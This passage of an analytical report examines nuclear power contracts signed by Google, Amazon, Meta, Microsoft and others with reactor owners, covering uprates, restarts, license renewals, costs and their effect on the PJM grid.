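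Investors thought the Google deal was good for Constellation. Its shares closed more than 12% higher on 6 October, while Google's barely moved, according to 鲍's article *谷歌签下科技史上最大核能协议* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For every $100 billion a company is worth, a 12% rise adds $12 billion, nearly three times the planned spending on the uprates. The most likely explanation is that investors also valued the 2,700 MW agreement and expected more contracts like it. Nuclear stocks as a group rose sharply that day, so the deal may not explain the whole increase.

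In November, Constellation told investors about a product that extends the same approach beyond uprates. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is offering contracts that combine power from its existing plants with batteries, new generation and demand response. Developers can often build batteries in a year or two, so a customer might not have to wait until the 2030s for new capacity. But batteries only store energy, so a contract that relied on them would add fewer megawatt-hours to the grid than an uprate of the same size.

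## Amazon's contract at Calvert Cliffs

On 30 September 2026, six days before the Google deal, Constellation announced a 20-year power purchase agreement with Amazon at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland's only nuclear plant. Reports often date the agreement to October, when most of the coverage appeared. It covers 690 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). The plant's two reactors together produce 1,790 MW, and uprates will add 190 MW.

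### Where the 690 MW comes from

If Amazon is buying all of the new output, the other 500 MW most likely comes from the plant's existing production. An Amazon vice president said the agreement supports the plant's "continued operation and expansion", which fits that reading, but World Nuclear News doesn't give the split. On these figures, only 28% of what Amazon is buying is new. At a 93% capacity factor, the uprates would produce about 1.5 million MWh a year and the existing 500 MW about 4.1 million.

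The two companies also signed a retail supply agreement for Amazon's operations in the PJM region. Calvert Cliffs will send its power to the shared grid, and Constellation, as a retail supplier, can serve Amazon's sites from that grid, so the arrangement does not require a data center next to the plant.

The retail agreement may also determine how much power Amazon gets from Calvert Cliffs during refueling. With one reactor shut, the plant still makes about 895 MW, so Amazon would get its full 690 MW if it has first claim on the output. If it instead buys a fixed share, about 35% after the uprates, it would get only around 345 MW while one of the uprated reactors is down. Constellation would then have to supply the rest from elsewhere or leave Amazon to buy it.

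World Nuclear News gives neither a price nor a start date for deliveries. Amazon could start buying the existing 500 MW within a year or two and add the new output as it becomes available, or all deliveries could start after the first uprate. The new output is due between 2030 and 2032. Calvert Cliffs normally refuels one reactor each year, so Constellation will probably finish the two uprates in different outages.

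Each reactor has to gain about 95 MW, and better turbines can't provide all of that. The NRC allows each reactor to produce 2,737 MWt of heat, of which a little under 33% becomes electricity. Adding 95 MW with no extra heat would require an efficiency above 36%. If new equipment added one percentage point, each reactor would still need to make about 7% more heat, or almost 11% more without that improvement. Earlier uprates already raised the reactors' heat output, and the new ones would bring it to between 115% and 118% of the original level, not far below the limit of about 120% that reactor makers consider possible.

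### What the $3 billion pays for

Betz (2026), in *Amazon locks in nuclear power for 20 years as energy demand surges*, puts the investment that the agreement supports at more than $3 billion. Dividing that by the new capacity gives a startling result:

$3 billion ÷ 190,000 kW ≈ $15,800 per kilowatt

That is more than three times the cost of the Google uprates and about the same as that of the new reactors at Vogtle. If it were the true cost of the uprates, Constellation would have little reason to do them.

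But the money is also meant for work on the existing plant. Mirza (2026), in *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*, says the companies are backing "improvements and renovations", and Constellation (2026) refers to "continued investment in" the plant as well as its expansion. A plant that will run for another 20 years needs work that adds no megawatts, such as replacing old pumps, cables and control systems.

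None of these accounts divides the $3 billion between new output and longer operation. Assuming a cost for the uprates gives a rough split, with the remainder covering everything else. The first three rows below use costs from Constellation's other projects.

| Assumed uprate cost per kW | Basis | Cost of 190 MW | Left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,110 | Illinois uprates, without the turbine projects | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
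| $4,830 | Average for the Google uprates | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $5,930 | Byron and Braidwood turbines, first estimate | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $9,660 | Twice the Google average | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

The last row is included because the uprate may be difficult at Calvert Cliffs. Its reactors would end up close to the practical limit for their type, and the extra heat could require expensive changes to the plant. Even then, more than a third of the money would be left over. The middle rows seem more likely, and they leave around two-thirds.

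No split can be exact, because some equipment serves both purposes. A new generator might carry the extra power from an uprate and also replace a machine that would not have lasted until the 2050s. An accountant could reasonably assign its cost to either purpose. Constellation also said Amazon's commitment would help it "make progress" toward new power plants at the site, so some of the $3 billion could go to early planning for those.

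Spending $2.1 billion to keep 1,790 MW running for 20 more years comes to about $1,170 per kilowatt, even less than the cost of restarting a closed reactor. The agreement therefore looks fairly cheap if the plant would otherwise have closed, but expensive if the only gain is the extra 190 MW.

### The licenses and the risk of closure

The reactors first supplied the grid in 1975 and 1976, according to World Nuclear News. The NRC extended their original 40-year licenses in March 2000, and the current licenses expire in 2034 for Unit 1 and 2036 for Unit 2. Constellation wants to extend each by another 20 years, to 2054 and 2056. Constellation must apply by mid-2029 to be sure of keeping Unit 1 running while the NRC decides.

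Amazon's contract depends on that renewal. Even if its 20-year term began on the day of the announcement, it would run until 2046, a decade after the second license ends. The uprates also depend on renewal, because an uprate finished in 2032 would have only two to four years to earn back its cost under the current licenses. Constellation therefore can't sensibly commit to the uprates without also planning to run the reactors past those licenses.

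Constellation had already cited the closure dates when seeking a customer. In November 2025, Constellation (2025) offered Maryland up to 4,000 MW of "new and existing nuclear projects", to be built or preserved "with customer support". The existing plant made up about half of the total, uprates would add 190 MW, and the remaining 2,000 MW would come from new reactors that the company said it would explore. It warned that the two existing units would shut down in 2034 and 2036 without a license extension.

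That warning is true of any reactor whose license runs out, so it isn't evidence that Constellation would have let these licenses lapse. The economics suggest it wouldn't have. If the $2.1 billion estimate for longer operation is about right, repaying it over 20 years at 8% would cost about $15 per MWh, or about $18 if the money is spent about three years before the extra years begin. Running costs of $30 would bring the total to about $48 per MWh. At early 2026 prices, the plant would earn about $87 per MWh from energy and capacity together.

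A merchant owner would want to renew at those prices, with or without Amazon, and renewals are now fairly routine.

The counterargument is that prices may fall back to their 2023 level. The federal tax credit for existing reactors would cushion such a drop, but it ends two years before the first license does. Constellation would have to spend heavily on the extension just as the credit was expiring. If prices had collapsed by then, Maryland might have had to choose between a subsidy and a closure, as Illinois did in 2016.

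Calvert Cliffs was probably not in danger of closing this decade, and it would probably have stayed open beyond 2036 unless power prices fell a long way. Amazon's contract makes the plant's continued operation more secure, but it covers only about 28% of the existing output, and Constellation still has to sell the rest in the market or to other customers. There is a stronger case that Amazon made a difference to the 190 MW of uprates, because Constellation had said it could carry them out with a customer's support, and owners had abandoned similar projects when they had to rely on market prices.

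### The Amazon and Google agreements compared

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| New output | 190 MW, due 2030–2032 | 890 MW, due 2028–2032 |
| Other power | 500 MW | 2,700 MW |
| New share of the total | 28% | 25% |
| Plants with uprates | One | Six |
| Source of the other power | Probably Calvert Cliffs | No particular plant |
| Length | 20 years | 20 years for new output, 15 for the rest |
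| Investment | More than $3 billion, for uprates and longer operation | More than $4.3 billion, for uprates |

Google's deal is five times the size of Amazon's, but the proportion of new power is nearly the same. In both, a technology company makes an expansion possible and takes roughly three megawatts of other supply for each new megawatt.

The bigger difference is that Amazon can claim its money helps keep open a specific plant with known license dates. Google can't claim this for its 2,700 MW of existing power, because Constellation may supply it from any mix of plants, including gas. But Google depends less on any single site. A failed renewal at Calvert Cliffs would remove the basis of Amazon's agreement, whereas a problem at one of Google's six plants would affect only part of the 890 MW and would not necessarily affect the supply agreement.

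The investment figures aren't directly comparable. Constellation attributes the $4.3 billion to the uprates alone. Several of the reactors in that deal will also need license renewals before the contract ends, and any spending to keep them running longer will be additional.

### Reactions in Maryland

Amazon had wanted to build data centers at Calvert Cliffs as well as buy power there. According to WCBM's *Amazon abandons Calvert County data centers after community pushes back* (2026), when residents learned in February 2026 of a plan for three data centers on part of the plant's property, the county commissioners already supported it. Amazon filed a site plan in May.

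Opponents objected mainly to the project's effect on the land and water around Chesapeake Bay. Patti Stueckler, a Republican who ran for county commissioner, said she didn't want to "destroy a thousand acres of forest". The dispute became a major issue in the June 23 primary, when three incumbent commissioners who had opposed a moratorium on new data centers lost. On August 4 the county announced that Amazon had formally withdrawn its application (977 The Bay, *AWS Withdraws Proposed Calvert County Data Center Project*, 2026).

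WTOP News' *Amazon abandons plans for data center campus at Md.’s Calvert Cliffs* (2026) linked the decision to "fierce voter pushback". Amazon denied that politics had influenced it and cited business considerations. Either or both explanations may be true. The power contract followed eight weeks later, and Amazon can use the plant's electricity at data centers elsewhere in the PJM region.

Opposition extended beyond one county. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an environmental group, told WCBM that about three-quarters of Marylanders lived in places with a data center moratorium. Its Maryland director, Brittany Baker, wanted a statewide moratorium to allow time for regulations. *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) reported the day after the contract announcement that Governor Wes Moore, who had once promoted the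 industry, was now proposing more safeguards. The article described him as weighing an economic driver that organized labor supported against calls for regulation from environmentalists and community groups.

These critics argued about buildings, land and rules for the industry, and most of them spoke before the power contract existed, so their objections don't easily apply to it. Someone who opposes a data center in Lusby, the town beside the plant, might still want the plant to run longer.

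Household bills are a more relevant concern. Maryland's ratepayer advocate was challenging a separate PJM plan to buy power for projected data center growth, and warned that it could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). Amazon's contract differs because Calvert Cliffs is a merchant plant, so Maryland's regulators can't add the loss to household rates if the uprates run over budget. Ratepayers could still pay more if demand from Amazon's new data centers raises wholesale prices by more than an extra 190 MW lowers them.

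The companies respond that the contract helps everyone on the grid. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said it showed how "private investment can strengthen critical energy infrastructure", and Amazon said it would bring "significant new generation to the regional grid". Amazon's claim is fair for the uprates, which would increase the plant's output by more than a tenth. Constellation went further in 2025, saying that the 190 MW exceeded all of Maryland's existing wind and solar generation. It must have been comparing annual energy, because Maryland has far more than 190 MW of solar panels, and it probably excluded rooftop panels.

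## Technology companies' nuclear contracts since 2024

Amazon made the first large nuclear deal of the AI boom in March 2024, two and a half years before Google's agreement with Constellation. Technology companies have since contracted for four kinds of output: existing output from running plants, restored output from closed reactors that their owners reopen, added output from uprates, and planned output from reactors not yet built. The table separates these because headlines often combine them.

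| Buyer and seller | Announced | Length | Existing MW | Restored MW | Added MW | Planned MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Talen, Susquehanna | March 2024, revised June 2025 | To 2042 | 1,920 | | | |
| Microsoft and Constellation, Crane | September 2024 | 20 years | | 835 | | |
| Google and Kairos | October 2024 | Not published | | | | 500 |
| Amazon and X-energy, Washington | October 2024 | Not published | | | | 320–960 |
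| Meta and Constellation, Clinton | June 2025 | 20 years | 1,091 | | 30 | |
| Google and NextEra, Duane Arnold | October 2025 | 25 years | | 615 | | |
| Meta and Vistra, three plants | January 2026 | 20 years | 2,176 | | 433 | |
| Meta with TerraPower and Oklo | January 2026 | Not published | | | | About 4,000 |
| Google and Georgia Power | September 2026 | Not published | | | 96 | |
| Amazon and Constellation, Calvert Cliffs | September 2026 | 20 years | 500 (probable) | | 190 | |
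| Oracle, Point Beach | October 2026 | Not published | Not published | | | |
| Google and Constellation | October 2026 | 20 years for new output, 15 for the rest | 2,700 (not all nuclear) | | 890 | |
| Amazon and X-energy, Indiana | October 2026 | Not published | | | | 960 |

Excluding Google's 2,700 MW, which may come partly from gas plants, the contracts cover about 5,690 MW of existing output, 1,450 MW of restored output and 1,640 MW of added output. The planned reactors would supply another 5,800 to 6,400 MW. According to the published schedules, none of the restored, added or planned output had come online as of December 2026.

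### Output from running plants

In March 2024, Amazon paid Talen Energy, a merchant power company, $650 million for a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The campus was to draw up to 960 MW through a direct connection, bypassing the shared PJM grid. Federal regulators rejected an expansion of that connection in November 2024. In June 2025, Amazon and Talen replaced the arrangement with a contract for 1,920 MW, about three-quarters of the plant's output, delivered over the grid. Talen expected to switch to grid delivery in spring 2026 and to supply the full amount by 2032.

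Talen estimated its revenue from the new contract at about $18 billion. If Amazon took the full 1,920 MW for 17 years at a 93% capacity factor, the price would be about $68 per MWh. The price would be higher if Talen based its estimate on purchases that start small and grow.

According to World Nuclear News, Oracle said on 2 October 2026 that it would subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach, a Wisconsin nuclear plant owned by NextEra Energy. Oracle also said it would absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs that utility customers would otherwise pay. State regulators still have to approve the arrangement.

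Buying existing output involves no construction risk, and deliveries can start quickly. The buyer could still overpay if market prices fall, or lose its supply if the plant closes or has a long outage. It also can't claim to have added capacity, although it may be able to say it helped keep a plant open, as Meta does about Clinton.

### Meta's contract at Clinton

Clinton is a single reactor in central Illinois that began commercial operation in 1987. Meta's 20-year contract begins in June 2027, when the plant loses the state subsidy that saved it from closure.

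Meta's contract with Constellation is for 1,121 MW, but it is unclear whether that figure includes a 30 MW uprate. Inside Climate News' *Meta Strikes 20-Year Nuclear Power Deal With Constellation Energy* gives 1,121 MW as the plant's current output, so the uprate would raise it to 1,151 MW. In the table, the 1,121 MW includes the uprate. In either case, new capacity makes up less than 3% of what Meta is buying.

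Under the state subsidy, Illinois required its utilities to buy a "zero-emission credit" for each megawatt-hour from the plant and let them recover the cost from ratepayers. If Meta is buying only the plant's clean-energy attributes, it will be paying for nearly the same thing as the utilities, while Constellation continues to sell the electricity in the market.

The Illinois law set the credit at $16.50 per MWh and reduced it when market prices were high. Clinton produces roughly 9.1 million MWh a year, so the subsidy was worth at most about $150 million a year. Neither company has published the price Meta will pay. If it is fixed, Constellation will do better under Meta's contract than under the subsidy when electricity prices are high, because the credit would have shrunk.

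Constellation expects its contract with Meta to preserve 1,100 jobs and bring in $13.5 million a year in tax revenue, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. When the companies signed, the plant's license was due to expire in April 2027, two months before deliveries were due to begin. The NRC extended the license to 2047 in December 2025.

Meta argues that keeping an existing plant open has "the same positive effect as adding new clean energy to the grid". That is true if the plant would otherwise close. Clinton nearly closed in 2017, but power prices have since risen, and the federal tax credit for existing reactors provides a price floor through 2032. So Clinton would probably have stayed open for at least the first five years of Meta's contract. Meta's argument is stronger for the remaining 15 years, after the credit expires.

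The 30 MW from Clinton will go to the grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which neighbors PJM and which Constellation says covers central and southern Illinois, so it won't ease PJM's supply shortage. Constellation is considering a new reactor at the site, but Meta's contract doesn't require Constellation to build one.

### Restarts of closed reactors

Microsoft's September 2024 contract supports the restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019. This is a different reactor from the one that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation first expected to reopen the plant, now called Crane, in 2028. In the second quarter of 2026, the NRC approved a license amendment for its fuel and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission granted it a waiver. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said these approvals cleared the way for a restart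 in the second half of 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society.

Google signed a similar contract with NextEra in October 2025 for Duane Arnold, Iowa's only nuclear plant, which is also in MISO's territory. Inspectioneering's *NextEra Energy and Google Announce New Collaboration* (2025) gives the plant's capacity as 615 MW. A local power cooperative is to buy part of the output. The plant closed in 2020 after a windstorm wrecked its cooling towers, and NextEra hopes to reopen it in early 2029.

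The Tom's Hardware article *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* counts 2,250 MW of restarts "with backing from Microsoft and Google", but only two of the three plants, totaling 1,450 MW, have contracts with technology companies. The owner of the third, Palisades in Michigan, has agreed to sell its power to rural electric cooperatives.

A restart adds a whole reactor's output at a low cost per kilowatt, but the plant's owner may find that equipment has deteriorated during the closure. At Palisades, inspectors found corrosion cracks in many steam generator tubes, which the owner had to repair before it could restart the reactor. If a restart fails, the plant supplies no power, whereas a reactor whose uprate fails can usually return to its old output. Few other closed reactors are suitable, and no technology company has announced a contract for a fourth US restart.

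### Uprates before the Google deal

Meta made the first large uprate agreement in January 2026 with Vistra, another merchant owner of PJM plants. Vistra (2026) says Meta will buy 2,176 MW from Perry and Davis-Besse in Ohio, the full current capacity of both plants. Meta will also buy 433 MW from uprates at these plants and Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Uprates account for about 17% of the total, compared with 25% in Google's agreement. Beaver Valley's existing 1,872 MW isn't part of the contract.

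Vistra was due to start delivering existing output to Meta in late 2026 and reach the full level by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Vistra, Meta Strike 20-Year Nuclear Power Deal Amid Rising AI Demand* (2026). The uprates, which will supply the remaining sixth of Meta's power, will take until 2034, two years longer than Google's.

Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) notes that a previous owner had planned to retire Perry and Davis-Besse early. Perry's license expires in 2046, Davis-Besse's in 2037, and those of Beaver Valley's two reactors in 2036 and 2047. A reactor that finished its uprate in 2034 could have only two or three years left on its license. Meta will therefore receive much of what it has bought only if the licenses are renewed, and the same is true for Amazon at Calvert Cliffs. Vistra said after signing that it would begin planning to renew all four licenses.

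Google's agreement with Georgia Power, announced in September 2026, works differently because Georgia Power is a regulated utility, so Google can't simply buy a plant's output from it. According to World Nuclear News' *Google agreement to support Georgia plant uprates* (2026), Google will subscribe to a new tariff, a regulated price schedule, and receive credits for the carbon-free output of uprates at four reactors at the Vogtle and Hatch plants. The electricity goes to Georgia Power's system. Georgia's Public Service Commission still has to approve the agreement, and the public version of the contract is entirely blacked out.

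The 96 MW is Georgia Power's share of the gain. The utility owns about half of each plant, so the four reactors together would gain around 200 MW, with the rest going to the co-owners. AJC's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026) reports that the commission approved the Vogtle uprates in 2025, before Google had agreed to any payment. The commission has not yet approved construction at Hatch.

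*Georgia Power nuclear reactors to get huge face-lift, paid partly by Google* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Google will pay a premium that Georgia Power expects to bring its customers $900 million in benefits over the life of the units. The 96 MW would produce about 780,000 MWh a year, so over 25 years the benefit would be about $46 per MWh. That would be a very high premium for carbon-free credits alone. Georgia Power may be including other savings, such as lower fuel costs elsewhere on its system, but outsiders can't check this without the contract.

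In September, Google also agreed to buy up to half the capacity of Finland's Loviisa plant until 2050. The agreement gives the plant's owner, Fortum, more certainty about paying for uprates and longer operation.

### New reactors

In October 2024, Google and Amazon backed different reactor developers within days of each other. Google's agreement with Kairos Power is for 500 MW by 2035. The first plant, Hermes 2 in Tennessee, is due to start in 2030. Kairos raised Hermes 2's planned output from 28 to 50 MW, according to ESG Today's *Google Signs Deal to Power Data Centers from Advanced Nuclear Plant*. Later plants will have to supply the other 90% of the planned capacity. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy Hermes 2's electricity for its grid and pass the clean-energy attributes to Google.

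Amazon led a $500 million investment in X-energy, which is developing an 80 MW reactor. The first project Amazon backed is Cascade, in Washington State. Amazon has the right to buy power from its first four reactors (320 MW), and the project could grow to 960 MW. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) reported on 30 November that the NRC had not received an application for a construction permit. A second project followed in October 2026, a 960 MW plant planned for a retired coal site in Indiana, with an uncertain timetable in the 2030s (Udinmwen, *X-energy and Amazon plan 12 nuclear reactors*, 2026).

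Meta has the largest plans. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* puts Meta's January 2026 agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo at up to 6,600 MW by 2035. Vistra accounts for 2,609 MW of that, leaving about 4,000 MW for TerraPower and Oklo, neither of which has completed a commercial power reactor. Meta is helping TerraPower develop up to eight sodium-cooled reactors but hasn't committed to buying power from all of them.

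Agreements for new reactor designs carry the most risk. The developers need licenses, factories, customers for later units and fuel that is more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel and has few commercial suppliers. Costs are hard to predict before anyone has built the first plant. But new reactors could eventually supply far more power than uprates, because a successful design could be built at many sites, while each existing reactor can have only a few uprates.

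Adding 500 MW from Kairos to 890 MW from Constellation gives a misleading total. Constellation is modifying reactors that already run, and its largest uncertainty is when the work will finish. It is still uncertain whether most of the planned reactors will be built.

### Why buyers turned to uprates

The technology companies' 2024 contracts included no uprates. The companies agreed to 30 MW of uprates in 2025 and about 1,610 MW in the first ten months of 2026. Meta's search for suppliers helps to explain the change. In December 2024, Meta asked developers for proposals for up to 4,000 MW of nuclear capacity by the early 2030s, and it received more than 50 qualified submissions. But its first big nuclear contract afterward was for the existing Clinton plant, and the next included Vistra's operating plants. Existing reactors could supply power sooner than new ones.

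Speed was also one of Google's reasons. Corio writes that the fastest new megawatt often comes from existing infrastructure and that the Constellation uprates will arrive years sooner than a new reactor of the same size. The first Constellation uprate is due by 2028, while the Kairos plan would provide only 50 MW by 2030. The uprates are also much cheaper per kilowatt than Vogtle's new reactors.

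Restarts are even cheaper, but the best candidates already have customers. Existing output is available in larger amounts, but its buyers can be accused of leaving less for everyone else. John Ketchum, NextEra's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the data center industry was moving toward building its own generation, according to Nuclear News' *NextEra expands data center plans* (2025). An uprate lets a company say it has added supply without waiting for a new reactor.

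Plant owners had also become more willing to carry out uprates. Constellation was already reconsidering canceled uprates in 2023 because of federal tax credits. The technology companies' contracts came later, so they can't be the only reason for the renewed interest.

In most of these deals, uprates account for the smaller share of the power. Meta's agreement with Vistra, Amazon's at Calvert Cliffs and Google's with Constellation together include 1,513 MW of uprates and 5,376 MW of other power, a ratio of about 1 to 3.6. Combining the two secures revenue for the owner from plants it has already paid for and lets the buyer receive power while it waits for the new capacity.

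Dominguez defended the use of existing plants in August 2026, saying the early data economy couldn't grow if every data center had to wait for a new power plant. His point about timing is fair, but more generation will still be needed later. Constellation also has an obvious interest in selling its existing output at a good price.

Uprates can't meet that need for long. The 1,640 MW already under contract is about a third of the 5,000 MW that Fidlow estimates the US fleet could add. Canary Media argues that a real nuclear revival would also require restarts and new reactors. Buyers seem to agree, since Google, Amazon and Meta have kept their agreements with reactor developers.

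Google has also included software in its deals with more than one power company. NextEra agreed in December 2025 to use Google Cloud and Google's AI across its business, and the two companies are developing large data center campuses together. Google has a similar technology agreement with Constellation. Google has another reason to prefer a deal when the supplier is also a cloud customer, although nothing published shows how much this affected its choice of uprates.

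### Whether Google's uprate deal is the largest

Vistra said in January that its 433 MW of uprates for Meta would be the largest nuclear uprates supported by a corporate customer in the United States. Google's agreement, which followed about nine months later, is more than twice that size and is now the largest uprate project by total megawatts between a nuclear operator and a technology company.

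| Agreement | Added MW | Reactors | Average MW per reactor | Increase over current output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Constellation | 890 | 11 | 81 | About 7% |
| Meta and Vistra | 433 | 4 | 108 | 11% |
| Amazon and Constellation | 190 | 2 | 95 | 11% |
| Google and Georgia Power | About 200 for all owners | 4 | 50 | About 5% |
| Meta and Constellation, Clinton | 30 | 1 | 30 | 3% |

Google's lead comes from the number of reactors. Vistra plans a larger increase at each one, and so does Constellation at Calvert Cliffs.

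The ranking is fairly secure even if Google's project shrinks. The total would be 732 MW without the 158 MW of turbine work that Constellation had already planned at Byron and Braidwood, or 547 MW without the estimated 343 MW at Limerick. It would fall below Meta's 433 MW only if both were excluded, to 389 MW.

The claim applies only to agreements with technology companies. Exelon's canceled 2009 program aimed for at least 1,300 MW of uprates without a technology company as a customer. Meta's January nuclear agreements also cover more capacity than Google's, up to 6,600 MW, although most of that is existing output or reactors that may never be built.

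### Walmart and the other 890 megawatts

In June 2026, Walmart agreed to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois. The contract has two 15-year terms, beginning in 2029 and 2030, and will mainly supply an automated distribution center for perishable food, according to the American Nuclear Society. It was Walmart's first nuclear contract and, Constellation says, the first in the United States between a large retailer and a nuclear plant.

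The agreement supports a 30 MW uprate, so about 17% of the power is new, the same share as in Meta's deal with Vistra. Constellation said it had already planned the uprate but had never announced it. Across two reactors, 30 MW is an increase of about 1.6%, which is small enough to achieve with more accurate flowmeters.

Owners of nuclear plants have alternatives to selling to technology companies. In December 2025, NextEra renewed a contract to sell 168 MW from Point Beach to WPPI Energy, which supplies 51 locally owned utilities in the Midwest. The US government is also a Constellation customer. Neither buyer, however, has supported an uprate program on the scale of Google's or Meta's.

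The 890 MW in Constellation's August 2026 results is existing output sold under other contracts, including Walmart's. It is separate from Google's 890 MW, which is all new output.

Constellation named only one customer in those results, Walmart, which accounts for 176 MW of the quarter's 920 MW. The unnamed buyers of the other roughly 744 MW may include technology companies, so the table at the start of this section may omit existing contracts.

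### Contracts in November and December 2026

No new nuclear contract with a technology company had become widely known by early December. In late November, Google's was still the newest one listed on Constellation's home page, *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*. Constellation was instead promoting its hybrid contracts, which Dominguez described as a way to pair its existing plants "with incremental capacity", according to Martucci. X-energy hired the engineering company Fluor for the Cascade project in November.

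## What the contracts add to the grid and to Google's clean-energy claims

The uprated reactors will feed electricity into PJM's shared grid, and Google's data centers will draw from it. Power flows along whatever lines are available, so a data center in Virginia runs mostly on nearby plants, whether or not Google has a contract with a reactor in Illinois.

The contracts affect the physical supply of electricity only if they change whether someone builds, expands or closes a plant. They also determine who pays whom and which clean-energy claims each party may make. Walmart's contract at Dresden, for example, covers energy, environmental attributes and capacity, according to Constellation (2026), while Meta's at Clinton covers the attributes without the energy. Constellation said Microsoft's purchase from Three Mile Island would help "match" the power that Microsoft's data centers in PJM use.

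### The balance of supply and demand

A simple subtraction gives the effect on the grid:

other supply needed = Google's new demand − new output from the uprates

If Google adds 3,590 MW of demand, the uprates cover 890 MW, leaving 2,700 MW for other sources to supply. The supply agreement is also for 2,700 MW, but it doesn't fill the gap, because the plants that supply it already serve other customers. As Constellation says, the agreement takes no plant off the grid. But if Google's new data centers use 2,700 MW of existing output, other suppliers have to replace it for those customers.

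The gap shrinks if some of the 3,590 MW is for data centers Google already runs, because Google's previous suppliers then have power to sell to others.

| Share of the 3,590 MW that is new demand | New demand | Balance after the uprates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,590 MW | 2,700 MW short |
| Three-quarters | 2,690 MW | 1,800 MW short |
| Half | 1,795 MW | 905 MW short |
| A quarter | 900 MW | About even |
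| None | 0 MW | 890 MW spare |

The companies did not disclose in their announcements how much power Google uses or expects to use in PJM, but its worldwide consumption gives a rough limit. Google's data centers used about 30.8 million MWh worldwide in 2024, according to its environmental report. The two Constellation contracts would together supply about as much, roughly 31 million MWh a year, if Google takes the full 2,700 MW around the clock.

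Only part of that use was in PJM, so most of the contracted power is probably for growth since then. If a third of it was there, Google's existing demand in PJM would be about 1,170 MW and its new demand 2,420 MW, and the grid would still be 1,530 MW short after the uprates.

Google said in July 2025 that it would spend $25 billion over two years on data centers and AI infrastructure in the PJM region. Converting that to megawatts is guesswork. The money would pay for about 600 MW at $40 million per megawatt for a data center full of AI chips, or about 2,100 MW at $12 million per megawatt for the building and its power equipment alone.

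Timing makes the gap worse, because a data center can open years before the last uprate is finished. In the example below, Google adds 450 MW of demand each year starting in 2027. Constellation finishes half the turbine work at Byron and Braidwood by the end of 2028. It finishes the other half, along with the work at Salem and one Limerick reactor, by the end of 2030.

| End of year | Google's new demand | Uprates running | Other supply needed |
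|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 450 MW | 0 MW | 450 MW |
| 2028 | 900 MW | 80 MW | 820 MW |
| 2030 | 1,800 MW | 426 MW | 1,374 MW |
| 2032 | 2,700 MW | 890 MW | 1,810 MW |

At this pace, demand grows faster than the uprates add capacity throughout the period. PJM is already short of capacity, so how much is added in the early years matters as much as the final total. The hybrid contracts that Martucci describes could help in those years, but Google hasn't announced one.

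### Whether the 890 MW is additional

The subtraction above credits Google with all 890 MW. That is fair only if the output is additional, meaning it would not exist without the contract.

There is good evidence that Constellation wanted a buyer before investing. In July 2025, it said it was "working to secure customer commitments" to add 340 MW at Limerick. The published figures imply 343 MW for the Pennsylvania plant in the Google deal, an almost exact match, so that plant is almost certainly Limerick. After signing with Google and Amazon, Constellation said the two agreements had "incentivised" its investment of more than $7 billion, according to World Nuclear News.

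Constellation had announced much of the work before Google signed. In 2023, no technology company was backing the Byron and Braidwood turbines, and Constellation said a federal tax credit "helps make these investments economic". Its plan for about 1,000 MW of uprates across the fleet also came before the deal. A $2.4 billion plan for Limerick followed in July 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A big day for nuclear at the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit*. A year later, three months before the Google announcement, the *2025 PA ENERGY AND INNOVATION SUMMIT FACT SHEET* (2026) from Senator McCormick's office described the Limerick uprate as "proceeding".

 

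These announcements weren't firm commitments, though. Exelon canceled its plans for LaSalle and Limerick in 2013. The senator's office had a reason to report progress because it was tracking promises made at the senator's own summit. Constellation may already have been negotiating with Google.

Recent prices don't settle the question either. If Limerick's 340 MW costs $2.4 billion, repaying the investment over 20 years at 8% would take about $88 per MWh. The $2.4 billion may include other work, since it exceeds the roughly $2.3 billion that the Google deal leaves for Limerick and Salem together. At the average cost per MW for those two plants, repayment would take about $65 per MWh. The tax credits roughly offset the added costs of financing during construction, fuel and longer outages. A plant selling energy and capacity at early 2026 prices would earn about $87 per MWh, so without a contract,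 Limerick's uprate could be anything from clearly profitable to barely worth doing.

| Part of the 890 MW | Size | Status before the Google deal | Additional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron and Braidwood turbines, if included | 158 MW | Work under way since March 2026 | Probably not |
| Salem | 97 MW | License applications planned for 2027 | Unclear |
| Limerick | About 343 MW | Announced, but seeking customers | Probably |
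| Other Illinois work | 292 MW | Part of a general plan for the fleet | Probably |

On this reading, between 635 and 732 MW is additional. If Limerick would have gone ahead anyway, the low end falls to 292 MW.

Some of the benefit may also come from finishing the uprates sooner. If Constellation would have uprated Limerick by 2036 without Google, a contract that gets it done by 2032 adds four years of extra output, or about 11 million MWh, compared with 56 million MWh over the full 20-year contract.

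Google and the Department of Energy both take credit for added nuclear capacity. Corio says Google has "enabled" more than 1.5 GW through uprates and restarts, while the department says 94% of its 5 GW goal "has been identified". The tax credits, the federal loan and Google's contract may all have been necessary, but adding up the capacity credited to each would count the same reactors more than once.

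### Whether contracts keep existing reactors open

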